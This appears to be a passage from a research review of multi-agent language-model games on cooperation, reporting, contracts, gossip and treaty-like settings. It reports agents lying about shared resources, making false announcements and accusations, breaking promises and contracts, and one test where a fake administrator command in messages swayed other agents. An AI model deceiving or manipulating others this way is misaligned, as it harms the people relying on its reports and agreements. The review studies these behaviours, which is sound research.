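Backfire does best in five of the six settings where the prompt hints at or demands abuse. Agents in these settings file so many false reports that they soon get themselves removed. But Backfire does worse than random removal with the fine-tuned agents in the chatbot game, because it also removes compliant agents when they or the verifier make a mistake.

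EscRepVote reduces an agent's influence for making a false report but never removes the agent for it. Agents that make honest mistakes therefore stay, but so do frequent liars, until others successfully report them. EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scores below 1.77, so it is a sensible choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. It also used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings.

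Many of the smaller differences may be noise. In a separate test with four seeds, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against the fine-tuned marketing agents instead of 2.76. Against the chatbot agents told to win, it scored 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 at k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Ye and Steinhardt attribute such isolated peaks to chance. If they are right, chance could also explain RepVote's large lead over EscRepVote against the fine-tuned fishers. The score also measures how well a mechanism picks its targets, not how many violators it removes, so a mechanism that removes very few agents can still score well.

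These results also don't show that the mechanisms deter false reports. The only penalty mentioned in the prompts was a possible ban for the target of a report, and agents received no direct feedback on how the verifier ruled on their own reports. The mechanisms improved the outcome mainly by filtering out false accusations and removing accusers. Announcing the penalty for false reports in the prompt might deter some agents, but the experiment didn't include this.

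The agents were also designed so that half were compliant and half were non-compliant. Real groups may include agents that report honestly until a false accusation becomes profitable enough, and these would be harder to catch with a reputation score. The researchers also did not model accusers who write reasons designed to fool the verifier. A stronger verifier would probably help Backfire most, because a wrong verdict under Backfire removes an honest accuser.

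All the agents ran on open-weight models, and the comparison of mechanisms used only Qwen. The study provides good evidence that unrelated fine-tuning can lead to false accusations, but little evidence of how often commercial frontier models make them.

### False reports about the stock

Agents can also lie about how much of the resource is left. A sustainable cap depends on that amount, so whoever measures it can influence how much everyone else is allowed to take.

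In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the king both measures the pool and harvests from it. Kings who could misreport the pool almost always did, usually by understating it. With a pool of at most $120, GPT-4o's king was wrong by $17 on average and GPT-5's by about $30. Understating the pool encourages the others to take less, which leaves more for the king. Across six models, kings took an average of 65% of what the others had left, compared with 56% when they could not misreport. The lies therefore did more to increase the king's share of the harvest than to hasten the collapse.

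Subordinates could have caught the king lying by calculating the new pool from the previous round. In a separate test, o4-mini judged every announcement correctly, while GPT-4o-mini judged 6% correctly and Llama-3.3-70B 4%. But in the game, most of o4-mini's groups collapsed before they had an earlier round to check against, and subordinates had no way to punish a lie.

### Announced attacks and a biosphere that can't recover

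In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied false statements in a war game. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents build up industry and armies and can attack their neighbours. Polluting industry and large armies use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out.

The false information about the resource came from the researchers, who told agents that clean industry could restore the biosphere, although the program never let it recover. The agents' own false statements were about their plans. In most versions of the game, they could announce whom they would attack in the next turn, or that they would not attack.

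Agents' announcements did not match what they did next 44% of the time when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when it permitted lying. The researchers count every mismatch as a lie, including cases where an agent changed its mind, for example because its target had built up an army, so the increase is better evidence of deliberate deception than the 44%.

In most false announcements, agents either made a threat they didn't carry out or named one target and attacked another. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Because these percentages are of all announcements, they don't show how often agents broke a promise of peace.

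Announcements still seemed to help the group. With announcements, the biosphere ran out in 7% of games instead of 40%, although the average share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. In some versions, agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been. This barely changed the overall rate of false announcements, but more of the biosphere remained at the end (54% instead of 40% when the prompt didn't permit lying). A reputation system may therefore help agents discount false statements even if it doesn't make them more honest.

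Accurate information about the biosphere didn't reliably protect it. Groups that started with 10,000 units kept 57% when the prompt showed the current level and 73% when it didn't, perhaps because agents took less care when they knew plenty was left. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says the information reduced depletion. Groups that started with 2,000 units always used up the biosphere. Each condition had only five runs, and agents were never told the truth about recovery, so we can't tell how much damage the false belief did.

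Bertolotti, Roman and colleagues tested an earlier version in *An LLM-enhanced Agent-Based Model of a Sustainability Game* (2025), in which the biosphere really could recover. Their GPT-4o-mini agents saw the biosphere's true level and a forecast extrapolated from recent turns, but they couldn't send messages. When the prompt gave agents no strategy, several survived to the end in 39% of games, and every agent died out in the rest. When the prompt told every agent to favour clean industry, several survived in all 50 games.

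In the games without a strategy, the forecast covered an average of 7.2 turns when agents survived and 3.4 turns when they died out. The researchers had chosen its length at random, so longer forecasts probably helped agents survive. An agent that gave false forecasts might therefore do more damage than one that misstated the current stock, but neither version of the game let one agent supply forecasts to the others.

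## Contracts and mediators compared with repetition and reputation

Punishing, reporting and voting all depend on agents using enforcement well. Another approach is to change the game so that a selfish player earns the most by cooperating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare four ways of doing this without changing what the players want:

| Mechanism | How it works | Who carries out the sanction | What must be observable |
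|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet again | The injured partner, by defecting later | The partner's past moves |
| Reputation | Players meet new partners, who see their record | Later partners, whom the defector never harmed | Moves towards other players, and ideally what provoked them |
| Mediation | Players can delegate their move to a third party with a published plan | The mediator, by defecting on behalf of those who delegated | Who has delegated |
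| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | Whoever collects the payments | Each signatory's move |

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both players sign a contract under which a player who defects on a cooperating partner pays that partner 3. Each player's payoffs are then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
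| Defect | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so a player doesn't need to trust the partner or predict its move. Any payment above 2 would have the same effect, and neither player pays if both cooperate. Even selfish players have a reason to sign, because they would each get 3 points with the contract and 1 without it.

A mediator can produce the same outcome without transferring any points. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the partner has delegated, a player earns 3 by delegating too but only 1 by defecting independently, because the mediator then defects for the partner. If the partner hasn't delegated, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting. The mediator must defect for a lone delegator because,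 if it cooperated, the other player could defect and earn 5.

### Four mechanisms, one theorem

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Some games have an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another outcome, as mutual defection is worse than mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation each let selfish players reach the better outcome in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must also be high enough.

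The proof gives players a similar plan in each case. They do their part in the better outcome and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates. Under the contract, each player who does its part collects a payment from every other player, and the payment exceeds what any player could gain by deviating.

The plan for reputation is more demanding. Agents label every player good or bad. A good player becomes bad only by defecting against a good partner, so a good player who defects to punish a bad one keeps its label. To apply these labels correctly, an agent must know its partner's record, the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on back to the first round.

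Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism. For example, if everyone expects the others to reject a contract, nobody gains by being the only one to sign. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but models might fail to reach it.

### The ranking in practice

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They ran every combination of models three times and prompted each agent to maximise its own points.

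The models played a prisoner's dilemma (payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, whose business quadruples it. The second player decides whether to share the proceeds.

For both mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the group voted on the proposals. With mediation, each agent then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. With contracts, each agent decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

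When the models played once without any mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Since defecting earns more points in a single round, the models were largely following the prompt.

The next table shows how much the mechanisms helped, on a scale from 0 (the payoff if everyone defects) to 1 (the payoff if everyone cooperates). The averages come from the paper, and the other columns give its payoffs for each game, converted to the same scale.

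| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
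| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts had the highest average, but their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game. Repetition did best in the trust game. Reputation did worse than the other three mechanisms in every game, which is a more reliable finding than contracts' overall lead.

Mediation is probably more fragile in a group of three because one player's mistake affects everyone. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator, and a well-designed mediator then defects on behalf of the players who did delegate. Under a signed contract, cooperating is in a player's interest even if another player makes a mistake.

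In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may also be easier for models to understand, because they state the changed incentives outright, whereas a reputation system leaves agents to interpret a history. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions of the mechanisms. Contracts and mediators had an advantage because a vote could filter out bad designs, while agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a record.

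A contract can also raise the group's average payoff while leaving one member worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, so it is weak evidence about Claude in particular.

### Why changing partners weakens repetition

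With a fixed partner, the victim of a defection can retaliate in the next round. When partners change, strangers have to impose most of the sanctions and work out whether a past defection was unprovoked or a punishment.

The models didn't use reputation well, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. If agents don't check why a partner defected, a player who punishes a defector becomes the next target, and defection spreads. In the public goods and traveler's games, every model except the two Gemini models free rode or undercut its partner in 50% to 100% of first rounds, so many players had bad records from the start.

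A record of cooperation didn't help players much either. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Timing may explain part of this, since players lack a record only at the beginning, before anyone has defected.

The models don't seem to have calculated the value of a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma where agents saw only their partner's own record, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a longer horizon should make a good reputation more valuable. Showing agents more of the history, which the theorem's plan for reputation depends on, also tended to lower cooperation.

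### What happens when users pick the highest earners

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because the other models exploited GPT-4o's cooperation until it disappeared. The score rose from 0.587 to 0.992 with repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 with mediation, and from 0.801 to 0.999 with contracts. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation.

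Selection helps here because models that fail to cooperate earn less under these mechanisms. For example, GPT-4o earned little under mediation, so it became rarer. The remaining models then met more partners that delegated, which made cooperation still more profitable.

The result for repetition may not extend to large groups, since no game in CoopEval had more than three players. When Willis and colleagues simulated users copying high earners in a repeated public goods game, large groups lost nearly all the benefits of cooperation. Selection in CoopEval was also limited to six existing models, so it doesn't show that the mechanisms would withstand an agent trained to exploit them.

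### Gossip as a sanction

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results from reputation by letting agents talk about each other. In their main game, a donor can give up 1 unit so that a recipient gains 5. No two agents meet twice, and only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then publishes a message about the donor, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism, which every agent can read before later rounds.

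Publishing criticism doesn't reduce the critic's payoff, and it doesn't directly reduce the target's. The target is sanctioned later, when other donors refuse to give to it because of its bad reputation. Refusing saves each donor a unit, so they don't have to give up payoff to punish, as punishers usually do.

Suppose an agent alternates between giving and receiving, and each round counts for γ times as much as the one before it. If everyone gives and the game never ends, the agent's total from its first turn as donor is

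−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

where c is the cost of giving and b the benefit of receiving. An agent that refuses gets 0 if all later donors refuse it in return. Giving is therefore at least as good when γ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. The prompt set γ at 0.99. If the game has a known last round, backward induction predicts that nobody gives, even with gossip.

The table shows how often donors gave, as a percentage. "Endless" means that the prompt said the game would continue indefinitely, although the program stopped it after 36 rounds.

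| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |

Gossip greatly increased giving in the endless game. When the game had a known end, six of the eight models gave almost nothing despite the gossip, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o-mini gave almost every time when there was gossip, whether or not the game had a known end.

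The researchers also added a greedy agent that never gave and never published a message. As negative messages about it accumulated, the others gave to it less often. In another test, two agents refused to give, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. Agents running on most of the models still earned more than these two attackers, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

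Several differences from CoopEval could explain why gossip worked so much better than a bare record. Readers learn from the message how to judge an action, and cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues allowed agents to send only a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning. Donors also read in the prompt that the message would be permanent and could affect how others treated them, which comes close to announcing the sanction. Giving also produced a larger benefit, creating five units for each one given up, compared with two in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma.

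Gossip depends on witnesses telling the truth. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues derive, a recipient neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. Some messages were false even without scripted attackers. For example, a Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating who had given nothing. Public gossip would probably be less reliable when agents profit from discrediting a competitor, as in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing game.

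### Who carries out the contract

The main objection to applying these results to treaties is that CoopEval's program collects every contractual payment automatically. A treaty among sovereign parties has no such executor, so a state that breaks the treaty can also refuse to pay the penalty, and the contract's payoff table no longer applies. Mediation has the same problem, because a party could announce that it has delegated a decision and then take a different action. Repetition doesn't need an executor, so its lower score may be a better guide to what such parties can achieve.

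Agents sometimes break promises when nothing enforces them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board on which they often needed each other's coloured chips. Agents could promise to supply chips for a partner's later moves, but on average they failed to fulfil 32% of these promises, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. When a program carried out the agreed transfers, the pair's combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

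An incomplete agreement can fail even when an executor enforces it. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with contracts written as code, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language, which a judge model interpreted at each move. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few, but agents with ordinary-language contracts arranged fewer additional trades to cover the missing squares.

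Newer models also break contracts that aren't executed automatically. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in an 11-week catering contract. The models breached first in 16% to 90% of games against partners who complied as long as the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol breached most often, typically by withholding the final payment as a customer after receiving all the goods. Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to fulfil.

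The models had been prompted to maximise their own payoff. Telling them not to defect first, or telling them about repeated dealings, cut the breach rate to 3–13%. In Huang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, models without a stated goal cooperated about as well under an unenforced agreement as under an enforced one. An executor to enforce the agreement therefore matters most when agents pursue their own side's interests, as a treaty party's agent presumably would.

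The best reply to the objection is that parties can create an executor in advance by giving up control of something valuable. In the catering example, the customer could place the final payment in escrow with a third party that releases it on delivery. The customer would then have nothing left to withhold. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could deposit 3 points with a custodian before moving. If only one player defects, the custodian gives that player's deposit to the other. Otherwise it returns both deposits. This produces the same payoffs as the contract, and the custodian needs no power over the players beyond holding their deposits.

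This reply works only if the deposit is large enough and the custodian can tell who defected. A party gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperating partner, so if the custodian detects half of all defections, the deposit must be at least 4 points. The custodian must also hold the deposit where neither party can seize it, since a state could seize assets held on its own territory. If breaking a treaty could bring a decisive military advantage, the parties may have nothing valuable enough to deposit.

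## Games framed as treaties, alliances and regulation

No higher body can impose a climate agreement on sovereign countries, as Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues note in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). Most of the games described so far avoid this problem because a program carries out the penalties or players can't quit.

A treaty game in the full sense has four features. The players are named parties, such as states. A stated obligation shows everyone what counts as a violation. Each party chooses whether to join and can later leave. The parties themselves punish violations, which reduces their own payoffs.

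A party can withdraw from an agreement to escape a penalty, but it can also withdraw to penalize another party without outside help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses agreements to slow an AI race, says that if one side catches the other cheating, it can immediately abandon the agreement too.

Three studies with detailed designs have some of these features. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of a war game so that players gain by disarming. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates the dispute over Greenland, in which NATO's strongest member pressures a weaker one. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), models play a user, a developer and a regulator.

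| Study | Named parties | Stated obligation | Joining and leaving | Enforcement by the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukobi and colleagues | Seven European powers | Only what players promise each other | Players can make or break any promise | Yes, by rearming and attacking |
| Adl and Williams | Four countries, Greenland and NATO | Respect for Greenland's self-determination, which some prompts stress | Players can threaten to leave or weaken the alliance | Players can put pressure on each other, but NATO acts as one player |
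| Buscemi and colleagues | Roles, but no states | Developers should comply with safety rules | Users can refuse AI, but developers can't opt out of the rules | No, a separate regulator enforces them |

None of them has all four. *Welfare Diplomacy* comes closest, but its rules contain no treaty for the players to sign.

### Disarmament without deterrence

In standard Diplomacy, seven powers move military units around a map of Europe and negotiate in private, and the first to capture 18 supply centres wins. One player's gain is another's loss, so the group as a whole gains nothing by cooperating. Mukobi and colleagues instead ended the game after a fixed number of years. Every winter, each player scored the number of centres it held minus the number of units it kept. A power with five centres and five units scores nothing that year, while one with five centres and one unit scores four points.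 But units defend centres, so a power that disarms depends on its neighbours not to attack.

For a simplified map with at least six players, the researchers proved that mutual disarmament can be an equilibrium if the other players respond to any cheating by seizing the cheat's centres. Everyone does better by disarming earlier, but the threat then has to hold for longer. The one exception is disarming two years before the end, because a cheat then has time to rearm and take undefended centres, but the others don't have time to retaliate. With only one year left, the cheat presumably can't take enough centres to make cheating worthwhile.

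The experiments used GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and other models in ten-year games. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random, mostly by disarming together. The researchers then replaced one or two players with exploiters, which behaved like the GPT-4 agent until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, then switched to an aggressive program trained on standard Diplomacy. The exploiters disarmed to collect their points near the end of the game or once they had captured enough.

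Even a single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The models failed to defend themselves, kept disarming next to an obviously aggressive neighbour and did not organise a joint response. They still attributed peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks began. Each set of exploiters played only one game, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the transcripts make the failure fairly clear.

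It is less clear that these models were unwilling to punish. In a public goods game, each agent sees exactly who gave too little, whereas a Diplomacy player has to recognise an attack from moves on a map. A model that has not recognised an attack has no reason to retaliate. Better monitoring might have helped more than greater willingness to punish.

### Promises among newer Diplomacy players

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested models from 2025 under the standard rules. They had four of them play France in eight games each and used GPT-4o to identify France's promises and check them against its next orders. These are the percentages of promises that each model broke:

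| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support another's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit their freedom the most. A simpler explanation is that a player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires a correctly written order. Models often got support orders wrong, and the count of broken promises includes failures to act. If so, agents would find it easier to keep a treaty obligation to refrain from something than one to carry out a complicated joint action.

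The study doesn't measure whether models retaliate after a betrayal. Three of the four models sent more hostile messages as their relations with other powers got worse, but this doesn't show which came first. In standard Diplomacy, players have to attack to win, so an attack on a traitor may be ordinary expansion.

Two side experiments are relevant to retaliation. In one, the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, and the share of Mistral-Small's orders that held position fell from 59% to 24%. Some of the earlier models' failure to fight back may therefore have been passivity that a different prompt could change. In the other, Turkey tried to win over players who all regarded it as an enemy, and messages containing a fake administrator command improved their view of it in 31% of cases. An enforcer that a defector can manipulate this way is a weak deterrent, although Mistral-Small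 was again the only model tested as the recipient.

It is therefore still unknown whether current frontier models would punish the exploiters in *Welfare Diplomacy*. Rerunning the original test would answer this more directly than studies of broken promises can.

### The tipping point in an alliance

Adl and Williams ask why an alliance can deter outside enemies more easily than it can restrain its own strongest member. In their alliance-enforcement game, each of the other members can either help punish the strongest member's coercion, for example with sanctions or public condemnation, or stay quiet and hope that others act.

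If n others enforce, a member's payoffs are

joining: B − K/(n + 1)

staying out: W − Pn/N

B is what the member gains by upholding the norm and helping the victim, and K is the total cost of enforcement, which the enforcers share. W is the benefit of avoiding a confrontation. P is the cost to a member's reputation of staying out when everyone else acts, and N is the number of members. (The paper splits some of these terms further, according to how much a member cares about norms, fairness and its own gain.)

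Suppose there are ten members who could enforce, with B = 4, K = 12, W = 2 and P = 5. The payoffs are then:

| Others who enforce | Joining | Staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 |

A member should enforce if it expects at least three others to do so, and stay out otherwise. Everyone enforcing and nobody enforcing are both equilibria, so the result depends on what members expect of each other. If three members publicly commit, the rest have a reason to follow. Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's recent spending on Arctic defence as a signal of commitment that lowers the number of further allies needed.

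The example's result depends on the assumption that only enforcers benefit from upholding the norm. In reality, a small state that stays quiet is also safer if its allies restrain the bully. If we add the same 4 units to the payoff from staying out whenever somebody else enforces, joining is strictly better only when at least eight of the nine others enforce. Second-order free riding then makes enforcement much harder to start, and three committed members are far too few.

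The paper's simplified formula for the threshold is also unreliable. In the example above, where the alliance has only ten members, it gives anything from about 2 to 19, depending on how much of B comes from the norm itself and how much from helping the victim. That split doesn't affect the payoffs, so it shouldn't change the threshold.

### Eight models in the Greenland dispute

In the simulation, six language models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. Each round, all six simultaneously chose one of eight general actions, from a cooperative offer to a military threat. The models never played the alliance-enforcement game. Since NATO was a single player, no group of allies could reach or fall short of a tipping point.

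Adl and Williams report 3,604 completed games with eight frontier models, but many of these games did not involve a language model. Of the 3,615 games in the archive, which include 11 reruns, the researchers classify 2,185 as real, attribute 1,160 to a placeholder program, and are unsure about 270. They classify none of the Danish or Chinese games as real, so they base their main conclusions on the English games, 15% of which are placeholder output or uncertain.

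The table compares a neutral prompt with one that presented a US takeover of Greenland as a real possibility. The score combines four hostile actions (military threats, economic pressure, aggressive statements and threats to leave the alliance) with detected lies and violations of norms.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Coercion prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.065 | 0.248 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.073 | 0.233 |
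| Grok 4.2 | 0.089 | 0.213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.073 | 0.207 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.053 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.082 | 0.162 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.135 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.061 | 0.077 |

The models behaved similarly under the neutral prompt but very differently under the coercion prompt, so a test with only a neutral scenario would have missed most of the difference between Claude and Kimi.

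These scores don't show whether models enforce an alliance's norms, because they combine all six roles and treat a hostile action the same whoever takes it. If Denmark or Canada responds to an American threat with economic pressure, the score rises, even though the alliance-enforcement game is about this kind of punishment. The coercion prompt may have produced more bullying, more resistance or both.

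To test the tipping point, the researchers changed Russia's instructions so that it acted as a spoiler. They expected this to undermine the coalition and increase hostile actions, but the share of hostile actions fell from 22.2% to 16.1%. They still count the result as support for the mechanism, with the direction reversed. That interpretation is too generous, because Russia isn't a NATO member and its conduct doesn't change how many allies enforce. The result is also weak evidence for the theory if a change in either direction would fit it.

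Adl and Williams conclude that framing based on international law can offset coercion, but they did not test this directly, because the legal prompt replaced the coercion prompt instead of being added to it. In the English games, players took hostile actions 28.6% of the time with the coercion prompt and 10.7% with the neutral prompt. The legal prompt, which stressed Greenland's right to self-determination, did no better than the neutral one, at 10.9%.

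A fourth prompt, called "mixed", presumably combined the threat with the law, which would make it a better test. If the English games were split equally among the four prompts and between the two versions of Russia, the published averages imply a rate of about 26% under the mixed prompt. That is close to the rate with coercion alone, so a reminder of the law may have little effect once there is a threat.

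The study also reports how often players in each role contradicted their earlier statements. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 20% for Greenland, 9% for Denmark, 5% for the United States, 4% each for NATO and Russia, and 3% for Canada. Greenland had the highest rate with every model except Kimi. As the weakest party, Greenland may have changed its position more often because it had to react to the others, so these contradictions aren't necessarily attempts to deceive. These figures also include the placeholder games.

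The study's most striking claim is that three models, playing the United States, sometimes gained concessions over Greenland without any coercion, in 58 games overall (32 with DeepSeek, 17 with Claude and 9 with Kimi). However, 49 of the 58 were Danish or Chinese games, none of which the researchers classify as real. DeepSeek's 32 successes also all followed the same five actions in the same order. The researchers call this a playbook, but it could easily be the placeholder program repeating itself.

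### A regulator that pays to enforce

In the game by Buscemi and colleagues, a user decides whether to trust an AI product, a developer decides whether to comply with safety rules, and a regulator decides whether to be strict or lenient. If the user trusts the product, the developer and the regulator each earn 4 points. The developer loses 0.5 points by complying, and a strict regulator fines a developer who doesn't comply 1.5 points. The regulator loses either 0.5 or 5 points by being strict and another 0.5 when it imposes a fine, but it receives a reward r from the government for each offender it catches.

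In one version, users can't see the regulator's reputation. In another, they can choose conditional trust, which means trusting the product only if the regulator is strict. With the low enforcement cost, these are the payoffs for the developer and the regulator, in that order, when the user chooses to trust:

| Regulator and developer | Trust whatever the regulator does | Trust only with a strict regulator |
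|---|---|---|
| Strict, complies | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Strict, doesn't comply | 2.5, 3 + r | 2.5, 3 + r |
| Lenient, complies | 3.5, 4 | −0.5, 0 |
| Lenient, doesn't comply | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

With unconditional trust, a selfish developer complies if the regulator is strict at least a third of the time, since 1.5 × 1/3 equals the 0.5 it saves by not complying. But if all developers comply, the regulator earns more by being lenient. It has a reason to be strict only if some developers break the rules and the reward for catching them is high enough.

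Conditional trust can solve this. A strict regulator earns 3.5 points even if everyone complies, and a lenient one earns nothing because users stay away. But at the high enforcement cost, a strict regulator with compliant developers scores −1, so the benefit of its reputation no longer covers the cost of enforcement. At either cost, there is also an equilibrium in which users don't trust, developers don't comply and regulators don't enforce.

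The researchers used copies of GPT-4o or Mistral Large, both now old models, as the users, developers and regulators. In one-round games, the two models reacted in opposite ways to conditional trust, where users can see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust AI. Without it, GPT-4o's users mostly refused to trust AI, its developers were divided and its regulators were often strict. Conditional trust made GPT-4o more cooperative in all three roles, even when enforcement was expensive. Mistral's agents mostly trusted, complied and enforced without conditional trust, but did none of these things with it.

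At the low cost, Mistral's agents earned nothing, though they could have earned 4, 3.5 and 3.5 points by cooperating. In the one-round games, only Mistral's results fit the warning in the paper's abstract that conditional trust may damage the "social pact". GPT-4o's agents did better, but when the researchers gave just one of the three a personality, such as a cautious user or an aggressive developer, the agents usually ended up without trust, compliance or enforcement.

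In ten-round games without conditional trust, GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while those playing users continued to show little trust. With Mistral agents, trust, compliance and enforcement fell at first and then recovered. GPT-4o regulators generally became stricter when the rewards for catching offenders were higher, as did Mistral regulators when enforcement reduced their payoffs only slightly. When enforcement reduced their payoffs a lot and the other players were already behaving well, Mistral regulators became more lenient, as would be expected from the payoffs.

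The incentives are more useful here than the models' behaviour, which changed with the model, the number of rounds and a single line about personality. A treaty's inspectorate would face the same choice between earning money from violations and from a reputation for strictness. In the game, the regulator has perfect information and cannot accuse a compliant developer. Rewarding real inspectors for each conviction could encourage false accusations like those in the marketing game.

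### Few games about actual agreements

As of late 2026, almost no studies seem to have language models play parties to a climate, fisheries or AI agreement with monitoring, penalties and a choice to leave. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* takes the norms for its fishery from a United Nations code, but its players are individual fishers, as are the players who write laws in Rehm's game. Chupilkin's study of the security dilemma has armed rivals but no agreement to break, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has companies race to develop AI without an agreement.

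Several recent games use the language of diplomacy but leave out the difficult parts of a treaty. In one version of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt tells each agent that it represents a nation, that messages are not binding commitments, and that neither side can leave. In *TradeWar* (2026), agents negotiate tariff agreements for anonymised countries, and the program carries out what they sign.

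*Age of LLM* (2026) has two models fight a war in which either can propose a three-turn ceasefire. Once both accept, the program blocks conventional attacks, although a nuclear strike remains possible at an extra cost. Ceasefires hold because the rules prevent most violations. Either side can also propose peace, which ends the match in a draw. A player that expects to win has good reason to refuse peace, so a refusal would be weak evidence of whether a model would join a treaty that benefits both sides.

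The closest climate study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), uses no language models. Four identical agents, representing countries, learn by trial and error to make bilateral agreements, each consisting of a promise and a request. Stronger penalties can increase compliance and emissions cuts, but they can also discourage agents from joining and make their promises less ambitious. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, and its identical countries leave out many of the conflicts that dominate real climate talks.

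Even so, the trade-off shows why the choice to join matters. Suppose that ten countries join a treaty with a mild penalty and 70% comply, while six join a treaty with a harsh penalty and all comply. Seven countries cut their emissions under the mild treaty, but only six do under the harsh one. An experiment with fixed membership would show only the rise in compliance, which would make the harsher penalty look better.

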